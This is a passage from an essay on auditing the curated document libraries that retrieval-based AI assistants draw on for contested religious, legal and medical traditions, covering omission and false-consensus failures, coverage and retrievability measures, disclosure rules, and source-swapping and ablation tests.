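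### How a well-supported answer goes wrong

An answer that its texts fully support can misrepresent a tradition in at least five ways.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Karo's ruling on rice at Passover without Isserles's gloss | Adding the missing text |
| False consensus | Telling the member that the cremation rule applies in every congregation, as if all accepted it | Instructing the model to say who disagrees |
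| Wrong rank | Presenting a disputed view of women deacons as definitive teaching | Labelling each passage with its authority |
| A dispute frozen at one date | Giving an overruled case or a blocked vaccine schedule as current | Regular updates, and dates that readers can see |
| Text without practice | Repeating a rule that is still in the handbook but that nobody follows | Records of what people do, or a person to ask |

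Every short answer leaves things out, so an omission is a failure only when the missing position would change what the user does or believes about the tradition. A family planning a funeral for Thursday needs to know that some congregations decline such funerals, because theirs may be one of them, but doesn't need the history of the synod's vote.

A model can imply a false consensus even when its library holds both sides, by using a phrase such as "the Church teaches" or "doctors recommend". Naming the source ("the 1990 handbook permits cremation") avoids making a claim about everyone, although it will still mislead a reader who takes the handbook for the whole tradition. Models can also make the opposite error, as Lexis+ AI did when it made a settled rule about medical leave look unsettled. A blanket instruction to mention disagreement would probably cause more errors of that kind, so the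 model also needs labels showing which disputes are real.

A corpus that is no longer updated may show a fierce argument over something that members of the tradition have since stopped discussing, or little dispute over something they now argue about. A reader can't tell from the texts which has happened, and can learn from their dates only that something may have changed.

The hardest failure to repair is a corpus that leaves out how people practise the tradition. *A rich aesthete, a therapist, and a manager walked into a university* (2026), an essay that draws on MacIntyre, lists legal reasoning and medicine among the activities whose standards people have to learn by taking part. Suppose the invented church's handbook still has a rule that couples fast on the day before their wedding, but no minister has mentioned it for fifty years. If a new member asks how to prepare for their wedding,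 the assistant will tell them to fast and cite the handbook correctly, though any older member would have said not to bother.

Asad's essay argues that religious law has never governed "more than a fragment of social life" in any Muslim society. An assistant that draws on a library of legal manuals would have a ruling for almost every situation, so a recent convert using it could easily conclude that ordinary Muslims live by the manuals. The answers together could give a false picture of Muslim life even if each ruling was accurate and correctly labelled by school.

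### Who should decide what the library holds

One proposal is to leave the decision to the tradition's recognised institution, such as a synod, a supreme court or a medical academy. Members have already given that body the job of saying what the rule is. A software company that restores what the synod rejected is overruling its members, who cannot vote the company out. Novices, who include many users of these assistants, also have a reason to trust the institution before they can judge for themselves. MacIntyre held that a novice has to accept a master's authority in order to learn a craft.

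This argument is good for identifying the main rule but weaker for excluding other texts, because institutions often preserve dissent themselves. The synod printed the minority report with its proceedings, and the US Supreme Court publishes its dissents. A curator who removes such texts is stricter than the institution. The proposal also gives no guidance where no such body exists, as in Sunni Islam and Judaism, or where its current leaders have broken with the experts who gave it its reputation, as at the CDC.

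Another view is that the tradition consists largely of its recorded disagreement, so any library that claims to represent the tradition must include it. MacIntyre's definition supports this, and so does Gallie's claim that rival positions have "permanent potential critical value" for each other. A library also has a practical reason to keep losing opinions, since they need only a little storage and a label, and a court may eventually adopt one. Nobody in 1986 could know that the Supreme Court would later adopt Stevens's dissent.

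However, a corpus that held every published disagreement would still leave out people who didn't write, such as Asad's untutored parents. It might also make a tradition look more quarrelsome than its members find it, because scholars have more reason to publish when they disagree than when they agree. There is also no natural point at which such a corpus would be complete, so someone would still have to decide which dissents to include.

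A third position is that people should be able to choose a partisan library if it is honestly labelled. They already choose a congregation, a rabbi or a school of law, and a Maliki who wants Maliki rulings has no duty to read Hanafi ones. Committed advocates often state a position better than a neutral summary does. In Gallie's game, the fast bowlers become so good because they are trying to win over the other teams' supporters. Several openly partisan assistants might therefore preserve more of a tradition's variety than one balanced assistant used by everyone.

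Much depends on how the library is labelled. A library that contained only opponents of women deacons could not honestly be labelled "Catholic", since that names the whole tradition and the library represents one party. The label would have to identify the party and what is missing. Many people would probably still overlook it, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked a citation on fewer than one in ten cited answers. Gallie's conditions also suggest that even a partisan assistant should be able to say that its opponents exist and roughly what they hold, because using a contested concept properly requires knowing that others contest it.

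These positions conflict less than their supporters might think. A library could hold the record of disagreement, label each text with the rank the institution gives it, and let users restrict the search to one school or party. The main conflict arises when an institution wants a text removed. Marking the text as rejected seems better in most cases, because this records the institution's decision accurately and still lets readers see what it rejected. But an institution that believes the text endangers souls or patients will not accept that, and a builder who works for the institution may have to remove the text.

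### Neutrality and circularity

Critics may reply that no corpus is neutral, so the complaint applies to every library and is not an objection to any particular one. MacIntyre seems to support them, since he wrote that there is "no neutral standing ground" from which to reason independently of all traditions.

But an answer can be faithful to a tradition without being neutral. It has to state accurately who holds what and with what standing, and people on opposite sides can often agree on those facts. Both parties in the synod would confirm that a third of the delegates opposed cremation and that the synod tolerates the congregations that decline it. Some answers get more of these facts right than others. MacIntyre also rejected the step from "no neutral ground" to "all positions are equally good", arguing that it relies on a false choice between a view from nowhere and no truth at all. The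 objection does show that builders should not advertise a library as neutral.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because someone must decide who belongs to a tradition before they can say what standing a position has in it. How much dissent a curator finds will depend on that decision, from none if they count only the majority as members to dissent everywhere if they count everybody.

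Gallie's fifth condition, that parties to a real dispute recognise each other as rivals over the same thing, suggests a way to reduce the problem. A curator can start with people whose membership nobody doubts, ask whom they argue with as fellow members, and then ask those people the same question, continuing until no new names come up. The Maliki, Hanafi, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools each accept the other three as valid, so starting with jurists from any one of them leads to the same four schools. If different starting points produce the same group, the curator's own views have not determined the result.

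The method fails when one group recognizes another but isn't recognized in return. Conservative rabbis cite Orthodox authorities, but Orthodox authorities do not accept the Conservative ruling on rice at Passover. Some groups deny that their opponents belong to the tradition at all. Even breaking away doesn't always put a group outside the tradition, since Asad has more recently written that a tradition can accommodate "rupture, recuperation, reorientation, and splitting", in a passage quoted in Political Theology Network's *Genealogy and Tradition as Methods in Islamic Studies*. In these cases the standard remains partly circular. An assistant can still describe the dispute over membership and say who excludes whom, which takes less of a position than deciding who belongs.

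Recognition is also the wrong test for factual claims. If every doctor in a country treated opponents of vaccination as respected colleagues, the claim that vaccines cause autism would still be false.

### Curated libraries and the open web

A more practical objection is that a curated library, whatever its slant, is still better than the open web. The Icelandic study by Einarsson and colleagues is the best test of this so far. It used 287 questions about Iceland and the European Union that a language model had written from material on a fact-checking site. The service answered each question twice, once from its own library and once by searching the web. Between May and July 2026, five reviewers made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They judged each answer on seven yes/no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

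| Result | Curated library | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71% | 81% |
| Factually accurate, where it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Cited relevant sources, where it answered the question | 78% | 65% |
| At least one source flagged | 6% | 35% |

The library version's overall accuracy was low mostly because it left many questions unanswered, and responses that declined the question tended to fail other criteria too. Among responses that addressed the question, the difference in accuracy was too small to be statistically significant, but the library version cited relevant sources more often. This comparison is rough because the two versions answered different sets of questions. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions, only the web version answered 82 and only the library version answered eight.

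Reviewers could flag library articles only as outdated, so the last row is the hardest to interpret, even though it looks like the strongest evidence for curation. The web figure is more informative on its own. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In their written comments, reviewers complained most often about partisan outlets and opinion pieces.

The "experts" were five social science students, from undergraduate to doctoral level, chosen for their knowledge of European affairs. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might suspect such reviewers of favouring the EU. There is also little evidence on whether the reviewers would have flagged the same sources, because two reviewers each flagged a source on only six answers.

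Even so, the study gives some reason to prefer the library to the open web on the questions it covers. It doesn't resolve the complaint about one-sided libraries, because the alternative to a one-sided library is usually a fuller one. Its method also couldn't have detected one-sidedness, because reviewers judged sources one at a time, and every source can pass while the answer presents only one side. Einarsson and colleagues recognise this and recommend that future reviews include a separate criterion for balance.

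The library did worst on questions about the competing positions in the EU debate. In 59% of evaluations of these questions, its answer was judged not to have addressed the question, the highest rate for any type of question. This is to be expected, since the library's articles end in 2013. The service usually admitted the gap, which is far better than presenting arguments from 2013 as if they were current in 2026.

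Web search has its own problem with selecting sources. Across all 287 web answers, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, and the outlets it cited had audiences that leaned to the right of the population. In another experiment run a few days apart from this one, with the same model and questions but a different citation format, the service cited RÚV 50 times both with and without a list of trusted sites in the prompt, and the lean to the right disappeared. A small technical change seems to have unintentionally altered which outlets the service relied on.

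Reviewers noticed that several web answers cited weaker pages when the service's own library held a better article. The team had deliberately left the library off the list of preferred sites for the test, and suggests adding it when the service goes live. That should improve answers about how the EU works, but would do little for questions about what the two sides are arguing now.

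## Auditing the corpus: what is in it, what is missing and who decided

Finding out what a corpus leaves out requires an audit that compares the texts in it with those that could have been included and traces each gap to a decision. The builder can do the whole audit, but a customer or an outsider can do only parts of it.

### The inventory

An audit starts with a list of everything in the corpus, one row per document. Each row needs the document's title, author, edition, translator, date and licence, the day it was added to the corpus, and its status in the tradition, such as "in force" or "rejected". It also needs the number of passages the software split the document into, since one long text can dominate a corpus, as in ARCagent's case.

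The auditor should then check the list against the index that the retriever searches. A scanned document without machine-readable text can appear on the list but contribute no passages to the index.

Many builders publish only a total. An outsider can still estimate how many documents the assistant draws on, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. The auditor puts a set of questions to the assistant, notes every document it cites, and repeats this with a second, unrelated set. If the first set turns up n₁ documents, the second n₂, and m appear in both, the estimate is

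n₁ × n₂ / m.

Capture-recapture can estimate the size of a corpus from the documents an assistant cites. If one set of questions brings up 400 documents, a second set brings up 300, and 240 appear in both, the estimate is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500 documents. The method assumes that every document is equally easy to bring up. Some come up far more readily than others, so the estimate is probably too low, and it leaves out any text that the assistant never cites, whatever the question.

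### Written and unwritten admission rules

Suppose the invented church's second curator has a written rule to admit everything the synod has ever printed. An auditor draws 40 titles at random from the printer's catalogue, 20 from before 1970 and 20 from after, and looks for them in the library. The library has 19 of the later titles but only 7 of the earlier ones. The curator explains that nobody had scanned the rest. In practice, the curator was admitting only titles that already had a digital copy, although nobody had chosen that restriction.

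Sampling like this is more reliable than asking curators to list their rules, because they may not think of a habit as a rule. Language, cost and a cleaning script copied from another project can also act as unwritten rules.

The best-known example of such a script comes from general training data. In 2019, Google researchers built C4, a huge collection of English web pages, and tried to keep out harmful content by deleting every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that it had removed about 42% of the documents they classified as African-American English, against about 6% of those in white American English. It was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian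 people, many of which were neither obscene nor sexual.

Developers have since moved to subtler filters, but these also favor some texts over others, as Gururangan and colleagues showed with high school newspapers. In 2024, Li Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters to web pages whose creators had described themselves. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by subject, and some of the language filters missed English from certain parts of the world. Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's political leanings follow those of its training texts, and note that vendors seldom report on this.

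A curator of a small library is unlikely to want C4's list of blocked words, but a standard cleaning tool might include a similar one. A filter that deletes pages with sexual terms could remove *Lawrence v. Texas* from a library of case law, much of the moral theology from a religious library and most of the gynaecology from a medical one.

### Coverage depends on the outside list

To find what is missing from a library, the auditor has to compare its inventory with an outside list of the tradition's positions and authorities. The auditor should draw up this list before looking at the library, because afterwards it is tempting to leave off whatever the library lacks. Coverage is the share of the list that the library contains.

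An auditor audited one library for the invented church twice, using two lists. List A came from the synod's own index of decrees and printed minority reports. List B added views that ministers and elders in thirty congregations reported when asked which fellow members they disagreed with.

| Topic | List A: positions | Covered | List B: positions | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funerals | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
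| Marriage | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Baptism | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Who may preach | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| All topics | 20 | 18 (90%) | 32 | 20 (62.5%) |

Both audits cover the same library. It scores well on list A because its curator collected what the synod printed, and the list came from the same source. A builder who wanted a good score could choose list A and still report the result truthfully.

List B isn't always the right one, though. The library is missing three of the list's seven positions on funerals, but perhaps only a handful of families hold them. If the other four account for 94% of members, the library covers 57% of the positions but represents 94% of members. A member who wants to know what the church is like may care more about the 94%, while a historian of its disputes may care more about the 57%.

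The auditor also has to define "covered". Suppose three of the 18 covered positions on list A appear in the library only in their opponents' words. If a position counts only when its supporters state it themselves, coverage falls from 90% to 75%.

Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that calling a system biased assumes a standard, which people often leave unstated. They suggest asking instead what position a system takes and who owns it. For a coverage audit, this means publishing the outside list with the score and naming the people who wrote the list. Two lists by people on opposite sides of a dispute would be better still, because a curator would find it hard to dismiss positions that appear on both.

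### Texts that are admitted but never retrieved

A text can count towards coverage and still never reach a reader. Researchers who study search engines measure this with retrievability, which is how often a document comes up across a large set of questions. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) gives the standard formula. For a document d,

r(d) = Σ o_q × f(k_dq, c),

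where the sum runs over every question q in the set. Here k_dq is the document's rank for that question, and f is 1 if the rank falls within a cut-off c and 0 if it doesn't. The weight o_q can be the number of people who asked the question, or simply 1.

That study set the cut-off, c, at the top 100 results, which makes sense when people can scroll. For an assistant, an auditor should set c to the number of passages the model receives.

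Suppose the church's library has five documents on cremation, and the system passes on the best three for each of 100 questions.

| Document | Times in the top three |
|---|---|
| Minority report | 0 |
| Second leaflet | 40 |
| First leaflet | 70 |
| Synod's decree | 90 |
| Handbook | 100 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, sums up how unequal these scores are. With N documents sorted from least to most retrieved, and i as a document's place in that order,

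G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × r(dᵢ) / (N × Σ r(dᵢ)).

For five documents, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The top of the fraction is therefore −80 + 180 + 400 = 500 and the bottom is 5 × 300 = 1,500, so G = 0.33. If every document came up 60 times, G would be 0. If only one document ever came up, G would be 0.8 for a library of five and very close to 1 for a library of thousands. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) reports that other measures of inequality generally agree with the Gini coefficient about which search settings are least biased.

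The coefficient doesn't show which document has the lowest score, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. If the minority report and the second leaflet swapped scores, G would still be 0.33, although the dissenters would now appear in 40 answers and the church would lose only a leaflet. Inequality is also not always a fault, since a notice about a 1974 picnic ought to come up less often than the handbook. The auditor therefore needs the individual scores, especially for documents that are the only statement of a position.

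Scores also depend on which questions the auditor asks. A hundred versions of "Is cremation allowed?" may never bring up the minority report, while "Why do some congregations refuse?" might do so every time. If the auditor weights each question by the number of people who ask it, the second may hardly affect the result. *Findability* (2023) introduces a related measure of how well a document ranks for the questions it is relevant to. This is fairer to a specialised text, but someone must first decide which questions those are.

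*Re:CAP* (2026) describes the same gap in business systems. In its example, a research assistant answers a question about a central bank's announcement from the policy statement and the main news story, but overlooks the recorded dissents in the same corpus. Checking everything the retriever missed is impractical in a large commercial index, which may hold 100 million passages or more, but most libraries in this field are far smaller. A computer can run several thousand questions against 27,000 documents in an afternoon, so builders of religious or medical assistants have little excuse for skipping this check.

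*With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes a way to help searches find texts they would otherwise miss. Its software flags names a retriever is likely to miss, looks each one up in Wikipedia, and adds the article's opening paragraph to a copy of the document. The retriever can then find either the copy or the original. This could help a search find a minority report that names little-known people. But it also adds Wikipedia's text to a bounded corpus whose curator may have deliberately excluded Wikipedia. Using the copy only for searching and passing the original to the model would avoid most of that problem.

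### Editions, dates, licences and funders

The auditor should compare a sample of the loaded documents with authoritative copies, word for word where the wording carries legal or doctrinal weight. This catches bad scans, missing footnotes and wrong editions.

An audit needs to check dates topic by topic, because a library whose newest document is from last week may hold nothing written about cremation since 1990. Counting passages by licence and position together also helps to catch the imbalance that arises when only one side's articles are licensed in full.

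American regulators have written a short checklist for tools that apply clinical guidelines inside patients' electronic records. *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists the citation of the research or guideline, the developer who turned it into software, the dates of release and revision, and the funder of the technical work. A curator could use this list almost unchanged, but should add who paid for the guideline itself. If a funder has an interest in the result, the text needs closer examination, but that alone is not a reason to remove it.

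### Refusals, removals and the archivist's habits

A log of rejected and removed texts should give each text's title, the date of the decision, the reason, and the name of the person who made it. Without this log, an auditor who finds a gap cannot tell whether the curator rejected a text or had never heard of it. The record of changes planned at CERN would cover removed texts but not necessarily rejected ones.

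Two forms of documentation from machine learning provide some of the information needed to audit a corpus. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why its makers built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the same year for language data, record which varieties of a language a collection includes, who the speakers or writers were, and why its makers chose those texts.

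Either would improve on a bare total. But a datasheet can be complete without mentioning that a tradition is divided, so the datasheet for a contested tradition needs an extra section on the standing of each text. Datasheets also help only if builders write them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent document for a model.

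Archivists were deciding which records to keep permanently, a task they call appraisal, long before AI assistants existed. Most institutions produce far more paper than anyone can store, so archivists expect to discard most of it and have had to justify doing so. The English archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued in 1922 that the office that created the records should decide what to keep, because archivists' choices would damage the impartiality of the record. Theodore Schellenberg, at the US National Archives, replied in the 1950s that archivists had to choose, and should consider a record's value to future researchers as well as to the office that made it. Their disagreement resembles the one over whether a synod should decide what goes into its assistant's library.

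Archivists follow two practices that datasheets lack. Many archives work from a schedule that states in advance which kinds of record they will keep or destroy, for how long and on whose authority. A reader who finds a gap can then learn that someone destroyed the file under a known rule. Archivists also keep records from one source together, in their original order where possible, so that a letter stays next to its reply. A corpus curator who did the same would keep a minority report with the decree it opposed.

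In the 1980s Helen Samuels and other American archivists went further, proposing that archives start with the activity they want to document and then look for records of it, wherever they are. This method uses the outside list before collecting instead of afterwards, but it still cannot recover what nobody wrote down.

### A corpus under community control

C4's filter deleted pages by speakers of African-American English, who had no say in the decision. By contrast, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers in 2018 to record themselves reading aloud. It collected more than 300 hours of speech and used the recordings to build speech recognition for Māori.

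Te Hiku Media holds its data under the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, the community whose language it is governs the corpus as *taonga*, a treasure. Outsiders need permission to use the material, and the guardians can refuse projects that would not benefit Māori.

This corpus trains models rather than supplying passages to an assistant, but the arrangement would also suit a retrieval library. It makes clear who decided, and the people who live with the results can object to the decision. But someone still has to speak for the community. Māori has regional dialects, and a guardian from one region could unintentionally neglect another's. The invented church could address the same problem by giving the congregations that decline cremation a seat on its library board.

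Community control can also make an outside audit harder, because a licence that stops companies from taking recordings may also stop an auditor from hearing them. The guardians could publish a catalogue without releasing the recordings, which would be enough for an inventory and a coverage count.

### What the law makes builders disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model, such as those behind the main chatbots, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover every stage of training, including later fine-tuning. It need not cover material that a model uses only while running, such as in retrieval-augmented generation, unless the model learns from that material. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that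 the influence of such material on a model's output "may be significant", and says providers may choose to describe it.

The duty therefore does not cover an ordinary retrieval library. It could cover the same texts if they were used to train a model and the builder counted as the provider of a general-purpose model. Longbeard might have to publish a summary for its planned model Ephrem if it offered Ephrem in the EU, but it would not have to publish one for Magisterium AI's library.

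Even if the rule covered a library, readers would learn fairly little about what was in it. Providers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, and smaller companies list 5% or 1,000 domains. They don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and they have to disclose only limited information about licensed data. A reader might learn that a company had scraped the synod's website but not whether the scraped pages included the minority report.

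Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively but had found only five training-data summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

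American rules on medical software come closer to covering a retrieval library. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers describe the underlying sources in plain language, even for proprietary software, and identify guidelines by date or version.

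One of its examples is software that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. To meet the criterion, the developer tells clinicians how it selected the studies and makes the full reports available. In another example, the developer of a similar tool for depression withholds the full reports and doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient, so the tool remains a regulated device.

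The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways. The criterion concerns the basis for a recommendation, so a doctor could learn how a developer chose its studies without seeing a list of those it excluded. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device regardless of what it discloses, though the FDA does not enforce the device requirements for all such software.

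A second set of US rules, soon to be scaled back, covers certified software for electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of that software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, such as an alert for sepsis, including the criteria for selecting or excluding training data. The rules have never required an inventory of a retrieval library, and they do not cover a separate website that a doctor opens.

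In October 2026 the federal health technology office decided to drop the requirements for predictive tools, effective 28 December. The shorter checklist for guideline-based tools may also be dropped. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the whole paragraph containing both sets of requirements as eliminated, but describes the change as one about predictive tools.

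The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these disclosures during care and that the burden on developers discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. A hospital that still wants the information will have to require it in the contract. A diocese, a law firm or a hospital could also use a contract to obtain an inventory of an assistant's library today, since none of these rules will provide one.

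### Builders' reasons for secrecy

The most common reason for keeping a corpus secret is competition. A company that has spent years finding, cleaning and labelling texts doesn't want a rival to copy the result. The European Commission accepts this reason for training data, and designed its template to protect the details of how providers curate it. American developers made a similar complaint about the FDA's earlier guidance, from 2022. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* said the guidance's disclosure terms seemed "virtually impossible to meet" and saw no clear way to satisfy them without revealing proprietary information.

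This is a good reason to withhold ranking formulas, but a weaker reason to withhold the titles of source texts. Anyone can look up NICE's guidelines or the Vatican's encyclicals, and most of the work is in preparing the texts for use. A list of obscure texts that took years to find is more valuable, and a builder might reasonably show it only to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

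Builders may also worry about manipulation, since people who know exactly how a system ranks texts can write texts to suit it. This danger is real for an assistant that searches the web, but much smaller for one that uses a closed library, where a curator has to approve each addition. Licence agreements can also require secrecy, though a builder could usually name the publisher without revealing the price.

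A less flattering reason for not publishing a list of rejected texts is that it leads to arguments. Every rejected author could demand an explanation, and a small team would struggle to reply. Publishing the reasons by category, with the number of texts in each, would avoid most of these disputes and still show if the team had rejected, say, forty works by supporters of women deacons and two by opponents.

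For training data, the European Commission recommends a less demanding measure: letting rightsholders ask whether a provider has scraped a particular website. The builder of a retrieval library could do the same with a search box that accepts a title and returns yes or no. The dissenters who wrote the minority report could then find out in seconds whether the assistant had it.

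## Auditing the answers: swapping, removing and comparing sources

The dissenters can search the library to check that it contains their report, but this won't show them whether the assistant will mention the report to a member who asks about cremation. To find that out, an auditor has to change the sources and see whether the answers change. The largest such test so far concerns organ transplants, where each hospital gives patients its own handbooks.

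### One question, 102 handbooks

For *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centres and 1,115 questions from patient forums, hospital websites and patient organisations. A model, Qwen3-32B, answered each question from one handbook at a time, with instructions to use nothing else and to say so if the handbook didn't cover the topic. It answered the 311 general questions from each of the 102 handbooks and the other 804 only from handbooks for the relevant organ, which produced 48,056 answers. It then compared the answers to each question in pairs and gave each pair one of five labels.

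The Carnegie Mellon University team reported on the same answers in a follow-up, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026). The table gives both sets of results. The "absent" row covers all pairs, and the other rows cover the pairs that remained.

| Label | Example | Original study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | One centre gives dietary advice and the other's handbook has none | 78.9% | 91.1% |
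| Consistent | Both say to avoid grapefruit, which interacts with an anti-rejection drug | 7.1% | 22.9% |
| Complementary | One lists a drug's side effects and the other also explains how to manage them | 75.4% | 57.3% |
| Divergent | One allows exercise after 6 weeks and the other after 8 to 12 | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| Contradictory | One accepts living donors with an incompatible blood type and the other refuses them | Under 0.1% | 0.06% |

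The follow-up's figures are the ones to use. The original study reports 5,730,465 comparisons, but its design cannot produce that many. Its 311 general questions each give 5,151 pairs of handbooks, or about 1.6 million in total. The other 804 questions are each about one organ, and no organ has more than 26 handbooks, or 325 pairs, so these questions add at most 261,300. The follow-up counts 1,772,261 unique pairs and mentions avoiding double-counting from resumed runs, which probably explains the original's larger number. The original percentages for the last four labels also add up to only about 95%, perhaps because the model marked some of the remaining pairs as absent too.

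The handbooks very rarely contradict each other outright, with only 87 pairs doing so. Missing answers are far more common. The model found no answer in 73.6% of cases, and the figure for pairs is higher because a pair counts as absent if either handbook lacks an answer. Some of these gaps are reasonable, since a booklet for people waiting for a transplant need not cover life afterwards. But the rate of missing answers was 82% for questions about reproductive health, such as when it is safe to become pregnant.

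Two handbooks can diverge without either hospital being wrong. One kidney handbook recommends weekly blood tests for the first month, while a lung handbook recommends them every Monday and Thursday for twelve weeks, and the two organs may well need different monitoring. Differences between handbooks for the same organ are harder to explain. In 97 pairs of heart handbooks, both handbooks gave an answer on dental care after a transplant, and 52 of those pairs diverged.

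An earlier version of the system, with weaker retrieval and a smaller model, had found less disagreement. In the newer version, the share of missing answers fell by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and the share of questions with at least one divergent pair rose by 15.9. The rate of divergence within pairs fell slightly, by 3.1 points, but there were more pairs to compare, which explains most of the rise. If 7 of 26 handbooks answer a question, there are 21 pairs to compare, but if better retrieval finds answers in 10, there are 45. At a divergence rate of 15%, that means about seven divergent pairs instead of three. By missing answers, a poor retriever makes the handbooks seem to disagree less than they do.

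The original study concludes that stronger systems reveal disagreement that was already in the handbooks. The follow-up is rightly more careful, pointing out that the retriever, the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them all changed at once. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase in disagreement came from retrieval, or whether every new difference is really in the handbooks.

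This design isolates source-dependence because each answer has only one possible source. It shows how much an answer could change if a hospital replaced its handbook with another hospital's, but not how often a real assistant with a mixed library would mislead someone. It would work equally well with the schools of Islamic law or the federal circuits. The computing is also affordable. Li and colleagues put the cost at $1,300 to $1,800, and a library of 10 to 20 handbooks would need less than a day on one graphics processor.

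### How far to trust the judge

All of these percentages depend on the model that labelled the pairs. The original study validates it with an agreement score of 0.842, which sounds excellent. The score is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Here the judge agreed with people 87.7% of the time, and chance would account for about 22%, so κ = (0.877 − 0.22) / 0.78 = 0.84.

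Two people labelled 200 pairs without seeing the judge's labels. They disagreed with each other on 54, and the researchers computed the score on the other 146, which leaves out the hardest cases. The follow-up gives the results for all 200.

| Who is compared | Pairs | Same label | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two human raters | 200 | 73.0% | 0.655 |
| Judge and rater A | 200 | 76.5% | 0.706 |
| Judge and rater B | 200 | 71.0% | 0.638 |
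| Judge and both raters, where they agreed | 146 | 87.7% | 0.842 |

The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but it is weaker on the label that matters most, "divergent". The sample contained 40 pairs with each label, and the judge was almost perfect on absent and contradictory pairs. Its F1 score on divergent pairs, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.69. In eight of its 18 errors, it labelled a pair divergent when both people had labelled it complementary.

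The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. When the researchers asked the same model for only the label first and the details in a second request, it marked 45 of the 200 pairs as divergent or contradictory, compared with 80 under the main procedure. Some of that gap may come from shortened answers in the two-step version. Still, a difference this large means the headline rate of disagreement needs a wide margin of error.

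Qwen3-32B also wrote the answers it judged. Models sometimes favour their own writing, but that matters less here because it wrote both answers in every pair. A bigger problem is that the judge had only the answers, not the handbooks. If the model misread a passage when writing an answer, the judge could record a disagreement between two hospitals that agree. Finding these errors requires checking the answers against the original passages.

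A second judge model from another company is a cheap but partial check on the first. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) had a DeepSeek model judge whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, then had an OpenAI model judge a sample of 1,400 pairs. The two models agreed on 95.7% of the sample. That task was easier than choosing between five labels, and two models can miss the same things, so a second model doesn't replace human readers.

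### Removing a group of texts

Swapping sources shows what each text would say alone. An ablation test shows what a group of texts contributes to the answers that users actually get. The auditor picks a position, such as "some congregations decline to hold funerals with cremation", and counts how often answers state it. The effect of a group of texts G is

Δ(G) = p(full library) − p(library without G),

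where p is the share of answers that state the position.

Suppose an auditor tests the second curator's library with 40 questions about funerals. Models often word their answers differently from one run to the next, so the auditor asks each question five times, which gives 200 answers. With the full library, 84 of the 200 answers (42%) mention the congregations that decline. Without the minority report, 30 of 200 (15%) do, a drop of 27 percentage points.

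| Questions | Mentions with the report | Mentions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 26 (no change in any) | 24 of 130 | 24 of 130 |

To get an error range, the auditor should treat the question as the unit, because the five answers to one question are not independent. Across the 40 questions, the change in rate has a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the standard error is 0.41/√40, or 0.065. Going about two standard errors either side of the mean gives a 95% range of 14 to 40 points. Treating all 200 answers as independent would give 19 to 35 points, which is too narrow. The report clearly affects the answers, but the effect could be moderate or large. Adding questions would narrow the range much faster than repeating each question more times.

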